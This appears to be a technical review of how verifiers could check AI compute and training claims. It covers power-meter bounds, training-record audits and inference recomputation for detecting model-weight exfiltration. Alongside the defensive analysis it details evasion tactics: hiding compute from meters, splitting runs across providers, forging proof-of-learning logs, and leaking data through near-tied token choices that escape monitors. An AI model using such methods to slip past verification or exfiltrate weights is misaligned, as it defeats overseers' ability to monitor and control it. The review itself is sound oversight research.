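Arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits needs less circuitry. The data matters because a chip uses energy when bits switch between 0 and 1, so multiplying zeros takes little energy and multiplying patterns that flip every bit takes a lot. Energy per operation also rises with the square of the voltage, which the chip adjusts along with its clock speed. Fetching data from more distant memory takes extra energy, but the effect was small here because the test program, a large matrix multiplication, does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. The effect would probably be larger for decode.

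Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects on an A100, except for voltage. They could not measure that because their cluster did not let them fix the clock speed. Across the combinations they tried, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of 25. If the verifier knows that the work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

### How much could the operator hide?

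Kimpson and colleagues use these ranges to calculate the maximum amount of hidden work that a power meter could miss. They assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work ran in its declared format, which the verifier would have to confirm by other means.

Suppose the operator declares *C*(dec) operations. The verifier knows that each costs between *r*(low) and *r*(high), and that the overhead energy lies somewhere in a range of width Δ*E*. It has to accept any reading that an honest operator could have produced, including one from expensive data and high overhead. A cheating operator therefore does the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeps the overhead low, and spends the energy it saves on hidden operations, which cost *r*(hid) each. This gives an energy budget:

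*C*(hid) ≤ [(*r*(high) − *r*(low)) × *C*(dec) + Δ*E*] / *r*(hid)

The hidden work also has to fit on the chip. Let *C*(max) be the number of operations the chip could perform in the declared format if it ran at peak speed the whole time, and let *h* be the share of this capacity that the declared work uses. At most 1 − *h* of the time is left. If the hidden work uses a format that runs *γ* times as fast, the capacity limit is

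*C*(hid) ≤ (1 − *h*) × *γ* × *C*(max)

The operator has to satisfy both limits, so the smaller one is the bound. Kimpson and colleagues divide this bound by *C*(max) and call the result *β*. A *β* of 0.5 means the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to half what the chip could have done in the declared format.

As an example, take one A100 for one hour, with declared work in 16-bit numbers and hidden work in 8-bit integers.

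1. **Capacity.** At a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, *C*(max) is 1.12 × 10^18. The declared work uses 42 per cent of it, or 4.7 × 10^17 operations.
2. **Energy saved on declared work.** The difference between 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules, multiplied by the declared operations, is about 514 kilojoules.
3. **Energy saved on overhead.** The measured overhead varied by 41.2 watts, after allowing for error in the chip's energy counter. Over an hour, that is 148 kilojoules.
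4. **Energy budget.** The cheapest hidden operations cost 0.51 picojoules each, so the 662 kilojoules saved pay for 1.30 × 10^18 of them.
5. **Capacity limit.** The A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the remaining 58 per cent of the hour also has room for 1.30 × 10^18.

Dividing 1.30 × 10^18 by *C*(max) gives 1.16. The energy and time limits meet at this point, which makes it the operator's best choice. With less declared work, the operator runs out of energy first, and with more, it runs out of time.

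| Share of capacity declared | Energy budget | Capacity limit | Bound (*β*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The figure can exceed one because its unit is the chip's capacity in 16-bit operations, while the hidden operations are 8-bit and run twice as fast. Hidden 8-bit operations that take up 58 per cent of the hour therefore count as 1.16 hours of 16-bit work.

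The result also depends on NVIDIA's published peak speeds. At the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues' programs reached, 8-bit work was only 1.25 times as fast, and the bound falls to 0.91. They consider 8-bit integers unsuitable for pre-training a frontier model. If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, the bound is 0.66, which is probably the better figure if the concern is a secret pre-training run. An operator might still use 8-bit numbers to generate rollouts.

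### What a real schedule hid

The bound of 1.16 assumes the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, and a real schedule might not achieve all three at once. Kimpson and colleagues built schedules to see how much work they could hide. In a 10-second window, an honest run performed a set number of 16-bit operations on data that took more energy to process, then sat idle. A cheating run performed the same number on data that took less energy and filled the idle time with 8-bit work until its energy use matched the honest run's. The largest hidden load that passed the test was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, with 21.6 per cent declared. The theoretical bound for that much declared work is 0.72.

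So the true worst case for a meter plus a known format is hidden operations worth between 0.41 and 1.16 of capacity. Even the lower figure is about as many operations as a declared training run would perform, because an H100 doing useful training typically reaches about 40 per cent of its peak.

But useful operations take more energy than the hidden ones in this demonstration. Those used 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which does no useful work. When Kimpson and colleagues ran a layer of a real language model on real text, the more efficient of two versions used 2.54 picojoules per operation. At that rate, the energy that supported hidden work at 0.41 of a chip's capacity in the demonstration would support only about 0.09. This rough conversion suggests that a power meter limits useful hidden work more tightly than the demonstration's figures imply.

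### How the bound falls to 0.059

A verifier that knows more than the meter reading can lower the bound. Each row of the table adds one condition to those above it.

| Added condition | Bound (*β*) |
|---|---|
| The verifier knows the declared number format | 1.16 |
| It re-runs the declared work to measure its energy, and knows the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the measured language-model layers | 0.071 |
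| The chip was never in its lowest idle state | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work prevents the operator from overstating how much energy its data required per operation. The verifier's chip will not match the operator's exactly, so Kimpson and colleagues allow an error of 0.05 picojoules per operation. Four A100s agreed to within 2 or 3 per cent, which supports that allowance for chips of the same model. For chips from different manufacturers, they suggest an error of 0.2, which would raise the bound from 0.34 to about 0.54.

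The clock speed is a bigger obstacle. If the verifier doesn't know it, the operator can run the declared work at a lower voltage than the verifier did and use the saved power for undeclared work, so the bound stays near 1. The chip could report its clock speed in a signed message, the data centre could lock the clock speed, or an antenna might detect it from outside. According to Kimpson and colleagues, no verifier can use any of these methods today.

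Lowering the bound from 0.34 to 0.071 requires an assumption about the operator that the verifier does not measure. Kimpson and colleagues tested only two versions of one layer from Pythia-6.9B, a fairly small language model, and they do not claim that all useful work is as demanding. A verifier that assumes only that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers would have a bound of 0.23. This seems the safer figure to plan around, though it still requires knowing the clock speed.

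These differences matter at the scale of a cluster. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the A100 figures applied to them, a bound of 0.059 would allow up to 4.5 × 10^24 hidden operations, less than half the EU's threshold. A bound of 0.23 would allow up to 1.8 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. But Kimpson and colleagues have not extended their formula to many chips, and the operator could choose how to spread its declared work among them.

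All the energy readings also came from the chip's own counter, because the experiments were meant to measure the chip, not to detect cheating. An outside meter would also count losses in the power supply and perhaps cooling, which would widen the overhead range and raise the bound. But the formula uses only the total energy. A verifier that studied the whole power trace could probably tighten the bound, because limits on how quickly a chip's power and speed can change might rule out some hidden schedules.

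For now, power measurements are more useful for catching large discrepancies than for measuring how much computation a run used. If a meter shows more energy than the declared work could have used, something else ran or the declaration is wrong. If the reading is below that limit, a lot of hidden work could still have run.

### Splitting a run across providers

A developer that rents chips can keep each provider's estimate low by splitting the run among several providers. If it divided Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP equally among four cloud providers, each would see 9.5 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold. The developer would still have to notify the Commission, because the threshold applies to the model's total training computation. But if providers reported only runs that crossed the threshold on their own chips, none of them would report this one.

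The simplest way to split a run is to train with one provider for a few weeks, save a checkpoint, and continue with the next. For Llama, the checkpoint would need the optimizer's high-precision copy of the weights and its two running averages. These total about 4.9 terabytes, which would take a little over an hour to send at 10 gigabits per second. The developer needs no new training method, and the delay is trivial in a run that lasts months.

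The developer can also split a run across several providers at once using a low-communication method such as DiLoCo, though nobody has published a run of this kind close to Llama's size. In reinforcement learning, the developer can rent chips for rollouts from one company and for training from another.

To detect any of these arrangements, a regulator has to add up the computation used at every provider. Each provider must recognise that its customer was training, estimate how much computation the training used, and report it even when the amount is well below the threshold. The regulator must then work out that the reports concern the same developer and the same model.

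The sum is accurate only if each provider classifies its own workloads correctly. Suppose a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP uses four providers equally. If one mistakes its share for inference, the reported total is 9 × 10^24, and the run appears legal. With Llama's larger total, the regulator would need correct reports from only two of the four. Splitting therefore works best for runs not far above the threshold, where a developer may need to disguise the work at only one provider.

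A regulator could avoid the classification problem by adding up all the computing a customer rents, whatever it is for. That gives an upper limit on training compute, but a company that serves a popular model may rent far more than 10^25 FLOP a year without training anything. The regulator could use the total to decide which companies to question, but would still need to identify workload types to find out which of them had trained a large model.

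Identity checks would have to cover subsidiaries and front companies, because a developer could open each account under a different name. They would also have to reach beyond Europe, because a single provider that does not report could host the part of the run that pushes the total over the threshold. A developer could create the same gap by running that part on its own chips.

Providers could try to link the parts of a run by comparing hashes of the checkpoints that leave one site and arrive at another. An honest developer could use those hashes to document the whole run, but a dishonest one could break the match by changing a single weight before uploading the file, with no noticeable effect on the model.

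## Can a training record be checked without repeating the whole run?

A chain of checkpoint hashes commits an operator to one account of a run, but it does not show that training produced each checkpoint from the one before. To check this, a verifier has to repeat some of the training and compare the results. Repeating all of it would double the compute used for every run, and Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a small part of a run and still catch most false records.

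### Fingerprints from the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a five-step system that ties training records to the hardware, so that an operator has to account for what its chips held in memory.

1. At random moments, firmware briefly pauses each chip, hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory, and logs the hash where the operator cannot change it. The operator keeps the weights themselves. Because the timing is random, the operator cannot swap in harmless weights just before a snapshot.
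2. The operator keeps a record of every training run: the code and settings, the random seeds, the training data in order, and full sets of weights saved at intervals. It gives the verifier hashes of these.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of all the operator's chips. They confirm each serial number, read the log and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each logged hash, the operator produces the matching weights and the record of the run they came from.
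5. The verifier repeats parts of that run, perhaps on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, to test whether the record is genuine. If it is, the verifier can check it against the rules.

Inspectors need to see the chips because an owner with unlimited access can probably defeat a chip's built-in protections, and most ways of doing so leave physical damage.

The odds work as they do for spot-checking committed files. If a share *f* of the chips carries evidence of a violation and inspectors examine *n*, their chance of finding at least one is

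1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of chips are in violation and inspectors sample 300, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one violating chip. Some violating chips will not have logged a snapshot in time. In Shavit's examples, a chip logs one about every ten days on average, so it has a 95 per cent chance of logging at least one in a month. The inspectors' chance of picking a violating chip that has logged a snapshot is therefore 94 per cent.

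The number of inspections needed to detect a run depends on the share of the operator's chips it used, so large runs are the easiest to detect. If a run used 10,000 of an operator's 100,000 chips, about 30 inspections would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. Using fewer chips for longer gives inspectors more rounds in which to find them, and Shavit calculates that it lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent.

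He also estimates the effort needed to monitor a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice the size of the limit, because a snapshot from before the run crossed the limit does not show a violation. A verifier can correct for this by setting its detection threshold at half the limit.

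The firmware would have to find the weights in a chip's memory and distinguish a training job from other work, such as a climate simulation. Shavit saw no straightforward way to recognise training, so he would exempt some chips until someone finds a way. A more basic problem, which he leaves open, is that a logged hash is useless if the operator can invent a harmless run that appears to produce the same weights.

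### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

The test in the fifth step comes from proof-of-learning. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced this method in *Proof-of-Learning*, partly so that a developer could prove it had trained a model that someone else had copied. The developer saves the weights every *k* steps, along with the data and settings it used. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, trains for *k* steps on the same data, and measures how far the result is from the next saved set. It accepts that segment of training if the distance is below a tolerance, *δ*.

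To save work, the verifier checks only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, on the theory that forged logs contain sudden jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training, because a thief who had only the final weights would have to run the training backwards.

Later that year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described a way to forge a log with less computation. The forger fills the log with sets of invented weights, spaced so closely that each set differs from the next by much less than *δ*. The forger then alters the training examples so that they barely change the weights. When the verifier repeats a segment, the result is therefore within the tolerance.

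Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this forgery worked only when the verifier chose lenient settings. In one experiment, it worked when the saved weights were 100 steps apart and the tolerance allowed a 10 per cent difference. It failed when they reduced these to 10 steps and 1 per cent.

But they also found weaknesses that stricter settings do not fix. If the verifier always checks the largest changes, a forger can include a few genuine large changes and fabricate the rest. Fang and colleagues report that their own forgeries work under any settings and require a fraction of the computation that earlier ones did. They conclude that proving such a scheme secure requires a better theory of training, because nobody knows whether a given set of final weights could have come from only one training path.

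The problem Shavit addresses is harder still, because the operator did train the model and so knows the true record. The operator may also be willing to spend more on a false record than the run itself cost. Most of the fixes therefore restrict what the operator can do before and during training. The operator has to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a public random-number generator, so it cannot present trained weights as untrained ones. It also has to commit to its settings and data order at the beginning, before it can know which weights the chips will log. The verifier picks which segments to check only after the operator has committed to the whole record, and can keep some of its tests secret.

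### Which data did the model learn from?

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, combined these repairs with a new test. They calculate the random seed from a hash of the entire dataset plus a small number that the operator chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one example gives a completely different order, so the operator doesn't know what the weights will be when an example comes up and cannot design examples to push them in a chosen direction.

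The new test uses the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For a piece of text *d* and a set of weights *W*, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Memorisation peaks at the first saved weights after the model trains on *d*, then fades. If a record states that certain text came between the sixth and seventh sets of weights, memorisation of that text should jump at the seventh.

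The verifier can test 1 per cent of the data, using only forward passes. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. They tried the tests on GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million weights, and found the same memorisation pattern in the published weights of models with up to 1 billion.

| False record | Does memorisation reveal it? | Other evidence |
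|---|---|---|
| Joining two runs to hide the early part of one | Yes, memory of the earlier data stops at the join | An unusually large weight change |
| Inventing weights between two real sets | Yes, the claimed data leaves no peak | None needed |
| Skipping 5 to 95% of the declared data in a segment | Yes, with an upper limit on the missing share | Repeating the segment confirms it |
| Adding 50% more data of the same kind, or 5% of another kind | No | A larger weight change, and a mismatch when the verifier repeats the segment |

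A verifier can therefore show with fairly little computation that a model learned from the declared data, but showing that it learned from nothing else is much harder. The verifier does not have the hidden text, so it cannot test whether the model memorised it and has to repeat the segment of training that used it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data added in only a few segments. The tests would also miss small direct edits to the weights, and an operator might hide a large change by briefly lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. These gaps matter most for rules about dangerous data or hidden behaviour, since a developer can plant a backdoor (a response to a secret trigger) with only a few examples.

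### Why the same training gives different numbers

Even a genuine record often won't match a repeat of the run exactly. Computers keep a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits each long sum among thousands of parallel units, and other kinds of chip split it differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) adds that chips also differ in how they treat numbers very close to zero and how they generate random numbers.

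These differences build up. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), repeated training on one type of GPU gave identical results, but the weights drifted steadily apart on different types. Verifiers can limit the drift by repeating only short stretches of the run. As *SciCheck* (2026) points out, a few steps that start from committed weights and use committed data can be reproduced, apart from rounding differences.

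The verifier still has to accept small mismatches, which gives the operator room to cheat. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that the distance between two sets of weights reduces millions of differences to a single number, so different sets of weights can pass. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes logs in which a forger replaces some training examples while keeping the weight updates almost identical. Small changes can also add up over many segments. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives this risk as a reason to allow no tolerance.

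Xia and colleagues use settings that make a GPU give the same result every time, but the auditor has to use the same type of chip and the same software. In their tests of LoRA fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 repeated steps matched to the last bit. The full recording system slowed training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13 to 50 per cent, with a greater slowdown on longer texts.

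They also planted three faults in a 100-step run: a false report of the loss, a false report of the size of an update, and a skipped update. An audit of ten randomly chosen steps accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the operator had reported an update of zero when the true figure was 0.085. The audit stopped there after 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training itself. Only separate, targeted checks exposed the other two faults.

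Xia and colleagues tested whether an auditor could save time by concentrating on steps with unusual loss or update sizes. The time needed to catch learning-rate changes fell by 49 to 67 per cent, but the time needed to catch skipped updates, which did not look unusual, rose by 38 per cent. They set the number of checks using their knowledge of where the faults were, which a real auditor would not have.

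If the auditor uses a different type of chip, the operator can record its rounding decisions. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* proposes a method in which both sides calculate at higher precision and round each intermediate result. The auditor follows the operator's recorded decision whenever its own chip would have rounded the other way. Higher precision and rounding alone did not stop the two sides' results from diverging.

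Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, instead rewrote the mathematical operations so that every chip rounds in the same order. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s for about a month. Anyone can repeat any of the run's roughly 81,000 steps on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same numbers. Training was about five times slower than with optimised software, even with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, it was 12 times slower on one machine. A five-fold slowdown would have raised Llama 3.1 405B's chip-hours from 31 million to more than 150 million, so few frontier developers would accept it voluntarily. Using the same hardware as the developer looks more practical for now, if the verifier can get it.

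### Checking one block at a time

A company that sells fine-tuning may not want its customers to handle the model's weights. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose letting customers run the checks on the company's own site, in a trusted execution environment, which is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can prove which code it is running. The environment in their tests had 16 gigabytes of memory, too little to check a whole training step of a large language model.

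Their system, AFTUNE, therefore divides a run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. During training, the company saves and hashes only what enters and leaves each block: the intermediate results and gradients that pass between layers, and the weights and optimizer state at the start and end. Later, the customer picks blocks to check. The protected processor confirms that the saved data matches the hashes, repeats the block's calculations, and accepts the results if

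‖recomputed − recorded‖ / ‖recorded‖ ≤ *τ*

where ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares) and *τ* is the tolerance. What leaves one block enters the next, so the hashes form a chain back to the customer's data and a published hash of the original model.

| Model and block size | Extra training time | Data saved per 2,048 examples | Time to check one block |
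|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2 layers × 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4 layers × 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B, 2 layers × 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B, 4 layers × 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |

These figures are for a simple optimizer that stores little. With AdamW, the extra time for Llama with blocks of four layers and eight steps rose from 21 to 33 per cent.

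Checking is slow because the protected area runs on an ordinary processor. Training Llama on 2,048 examples took about a minute without AFTUNE. That run contains at least 128 blocks, each covering four layers and eight steps. Checking every block at 48 seconds each would take more than an hour and a half, although several processors could share the work.

Customers would therefore check a sample of blocks, and their chance of catching cheating depends on how many blocks it affects. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5 per cent of blocks would give an 87 per cent chance of catching a company that skipped a quarter of the steps. If the company poisoned a tenth of the data, checking 20 per cent of blocks at random would give only a 36 per cent chance of catching it, but checking 10 per cent of the blocks where data enters the model would give a 98 per cent chance. If the company altered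 a tenth of the weights at a single step, the customer would have to check half of all blocks for a 50 per cent chance of catching it.

The tolerance left little room for cheating in the tests, because planting a backdoor required weight changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences. But the tests did not include a change built up gradually over many training steps, with each part small enough to stay within the tolerance. The method also relies on the trusted execution environment being secure, which is a reasonable assumption for a customer buying fine-tuning but a risky one for a government inspecting a rival's data centre.

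### What would checking a frontier run cost?

No one has published tests of these methods on a frontier run, but the Llama 3.1 405B figures give a rough idea of the storage and compute a check would need. At 16.8 million tokens per step, the run had about 930,000 steps. Each checkpoint of weights and optimizer state takes 4.9 terabytes. A verifier with 128 H100s, enough for one copy of the model, would need about 13 minutes to repeat a step that all 16,384 chips finished in six seconds.

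| Steps between saved weights | Storage | Time to repeat one segment | Share of the run in 300 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 455 petabytes | 2 hours | 0.3% |
| 100 | 46 petabytes | 21 hours | 3% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 petabytes | 9 days | 32% |

Checking 300 segments gives at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one if 1 per cent are false. Short segments take little compute to check, but storing so many sets of weights would be very expensive. Choi and colleagues suggest that the operator could instead save weights rarely during training. The operator would then use its own cluster to repeat any segment the verifier chose, saving weights more often, and the verifier would check a small part of that segment. Choi and colleagues have not tested this.

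Random checks are poor at finding a single false segment, and an operator can use one to join two runs and hide a lot of computation. A verifier should therefore also check the largest weight changes, where a join would normally show up.

### Which properties can a valid record establish?

| Property | What the verifier can confirm | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | The FLOP that the declared updates required | Failed experiments, generating synthetic data, and undeclared runs |
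| Data | That the model learned from most of the declared text | Small undeclared additions, and who or what wrote the text |
| Settings | That the sampled steps used the declared learning rate and optimizer | Brief changes in segments that nobody checked |
| Starting weights | That they came from the declared seed or a known model | How that known model was trained |

Without a rule about starting weights, an operator could evade a compute threshold by reporting one long run as several shorter ones, each beginning where the previous one ended and each below the threshold. Requiring the starting weights to be generated from a seed prevents this for new models. For a fine-tuned model, the verifier would also need the original model's training record.

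A valid record does not show how much computing the operator did in total. Xia and colleagues make this point about their own audits, which confirm only that the checked steps agree with the record. The operator may have trained another model at the same time without recording it. Shavit's logged snapshots are meant to expose such a run, but only on chips that carry the logging firmware.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest kind of training to check this way, because the model writes its own training data during the run and the operator cannot commit to that data at the start. Choi and colleagues suggest that an operator that receives data in large batches could commit to each batch before training on it, but their protocol does not cover reinforcement learning. Even then, the operator could insert text from another source and call it a rollout, so the verifier would also have to confirm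 that the declared model wrote the text.

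## Can a verifier confirm that the declared model produced the outputs?

Rollouts and answers to customers are both text that the operator says a particular model produced. Checking that claim is easier than checking training, because the weights stay fixed and each output depends only on the weights, the prompt, the settings and some random numbers.

The operator commits to the model's weights, then logs every prompt and output along with the random seed and settings, and commits to the log. Later, the verifier picks entries at random, runs the declared model on their prompts and compares the results with the logged outputs. As with training records, the selection has to be unpredictable, and the number of entries to check depends on the share that are false, not on the length of the log.

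The verifier runs the prompt and the recorded answer through the model together, which gives the model's predictions for every token in one pass, called prefill. It does not generate the answer again, because one different token would change everything after it. Prefill also processes tokens 3 to 5 times as fast as decode, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

Recomputation can expose an operator that served a different model, altered the weights, or hid messages in the wording of the outputs. It can also find honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

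A match does not show what else the chips did, how the operator trained the model, or what happened to the output afterwards. The power-meter bound of Kimpson and colleagues assumes that the declared work ran. Recomputation can support that assumption, but it cannot detect hidden work. The log also has to include everything that left the machines. If the operator trained the declared model to leak information, its outputs would still pass the check.

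### Why an honest rerun differs

Some of the variation is deliberate. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software picks a token partly at random, favouring high scores. One common method calculates

*z*(*i*) = *ℓ*(*i*) + *T* × *g*(*i*)

for each token *i* and picks the token with the highest *z*. Here *ℓ* is the logit, *g* is a random number generated from the seed, and *T* is the temperature, which sets how much chance matters. A verifier that knows the seed can generate the same random numbers, so it should pick the same token.

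The seeds have to come from the verifier or from a fixed rule. If the operator could choose them, it could try about 1,000 seeds for each answer and send the one whose wording happens to encode a 10-bit message, and every such answer would pass.

Rounding causes the rest of the variation, as it does in training. In inference, the order of addition can change with the number of requests in the batch, because the software uses different routines for different batch sizes. The type of chip, the software version and the way the operator splits the model across chips also affect the rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can send a token to a different part of the network.

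Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. The model gave 80 different answers even though random sampling was off. However, when the verifier and the operator use the same random seed, more than 98 per cent of individual tokens usually match.

### How far does a token stray?

Karvonen and colleagues measure how serious each mismatch is:

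gap = *z*(verifier's token) − *z*(operator's token)

Suppose the verifier's two highest-scoring tokens are "big" at 11.32 and "large" at 11.30. If the operator returned "large", the gap from the top score is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. A token that scored 7.1 would have a gap of 4.22, which rounding very rarely produces. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was zero for at least 99 per cent of tokens. When the operator stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly worse, about one token in 100 had a gap above 1.

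A single token is weak evidence, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights on A100s and H200s, using 2,000 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. The table gives results for the noisiest of the three, a mixture-of-experts model called Qwen3-30B-A3B. The scores measure how well the test separates honest from altered output when it may wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

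| What the operator changed | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored the weights in 4 bits | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored the cache of intermediate results in 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The verifier missed the temperature change because it had to accept honest output from both types of chip, and the normal differences between the chips' outputs were larger than the effect of the change. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

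The seed makes the gap test harder to fool. A simpler test needs no seed and measures only how unlikely the text is under the declared model. An operator serving a cheaper version can defeat the simpler test by adjusting the temperature until the average likelihood looks right. The gap test still worked against this trick, which was the only deliberate evasion that Karvonen and colleagues tried.

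They also checked five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B to the public, using about 500,000 tokens from each. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the random numbers, so they did not need the companies' seeds. Groq's output was close to that of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertises. The other three differed more, but two used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove cheating. A dishonest company could also pass this kind of audit by serving the right model only when the temperature is zero.

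### How much could hidden messages carry?

An operator can hide data in an answer by choosing between plausible words. Where "big" and "large" would both fit, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over a company's inference server and sends out the model's weights this way. An operator could use the same method to smuggle out rollouts from a secret model.

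Recomputation limits how much information such messages can carry. If the verifier would accept any of *A* different tokens at some position, the operator's choice there carries at most log₂ *A* bits. That is zero bits with one acceptable token and one bit with two, compared with about 17 bits for a free choice among Llama 3.1's 128,000 tokens. In the experiments, only about 2 per cent of positions had more than one acceptable token.

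Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely rounding differences are to produce each token under the declared seed. They count a token as safe if this likelihood is above a threshold. Tokens below it are "suspicious" if they are among the model's highest-scoring options before the random numbers are added, and "dangerous" otherwise. The researchers tested four models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts.

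For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the amount of data that could leak to less than 0.5 per cent of what an unchecked server could send. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that outputs a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 per cent in one place and as 0.01 per cent in another.

That protects large models well but smaller secrets poorly. The 8,000 rollout chips in the earlier example generated about 15 terabytes of text in 90 days. Half a per cent of that is 77 gigabytes, enough for only roughly a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's weights but for 38 billion tokens of smuggled rollouts. Someone could smuggle out a few megabytes of LoRA weights within ten minutes. The proposal to block secret training by recomputing outputs calls for a limit of 0.01 per cent, 50 times stricter.

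The verifier also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested raising one at the first "dangerous" token. Over 250 answers, this rule gave a false alarm in at least 98 per cent of honest streams. It also missed every attack by an attacker who did not know the seed, because that attacker used only high-scoring tokens, which are classed as suspicious rather than dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so the result counts against this alarm rule more than against their scores.

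Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead combine weak evidence from whole answers. For each answer, they record whether any mismatch had a gap above each of seven thresholds. They use 125 honest answers to choose the thresholds and another 125 to set *q*, an upper limit on how often honest answers exceed each one. Every new answer then multiplies a running total by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the answer exceeded the threshold and 0 if it did not, and *λ* sets how strongly the total reacts. With *q* at 0.1 and *λ* at 5, exceeding the threshold multiplies the total by 5.5, and staying below it halves the total. The verifier raises an alarm when the average of the seven totals reaches 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, provided that the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay the same as in the reference.

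The new rule caught the attacker who didn't know the seed in all 1,000 test streams, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch, because it can limit its changes to tokens that were nearly tied, where honest runs also produce mismatches. The last column gives results for the fastest leak of this kind tested on each model.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest answers with a mismatch | Fastest leak tested, bits per token | Streams caught within 250 answers |
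|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models. Their honest mismatches more often have large gaps, which makes it easier for an attacker to hide, though four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, or around 30 answers of the length in these tests.

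### Reproducing every digit

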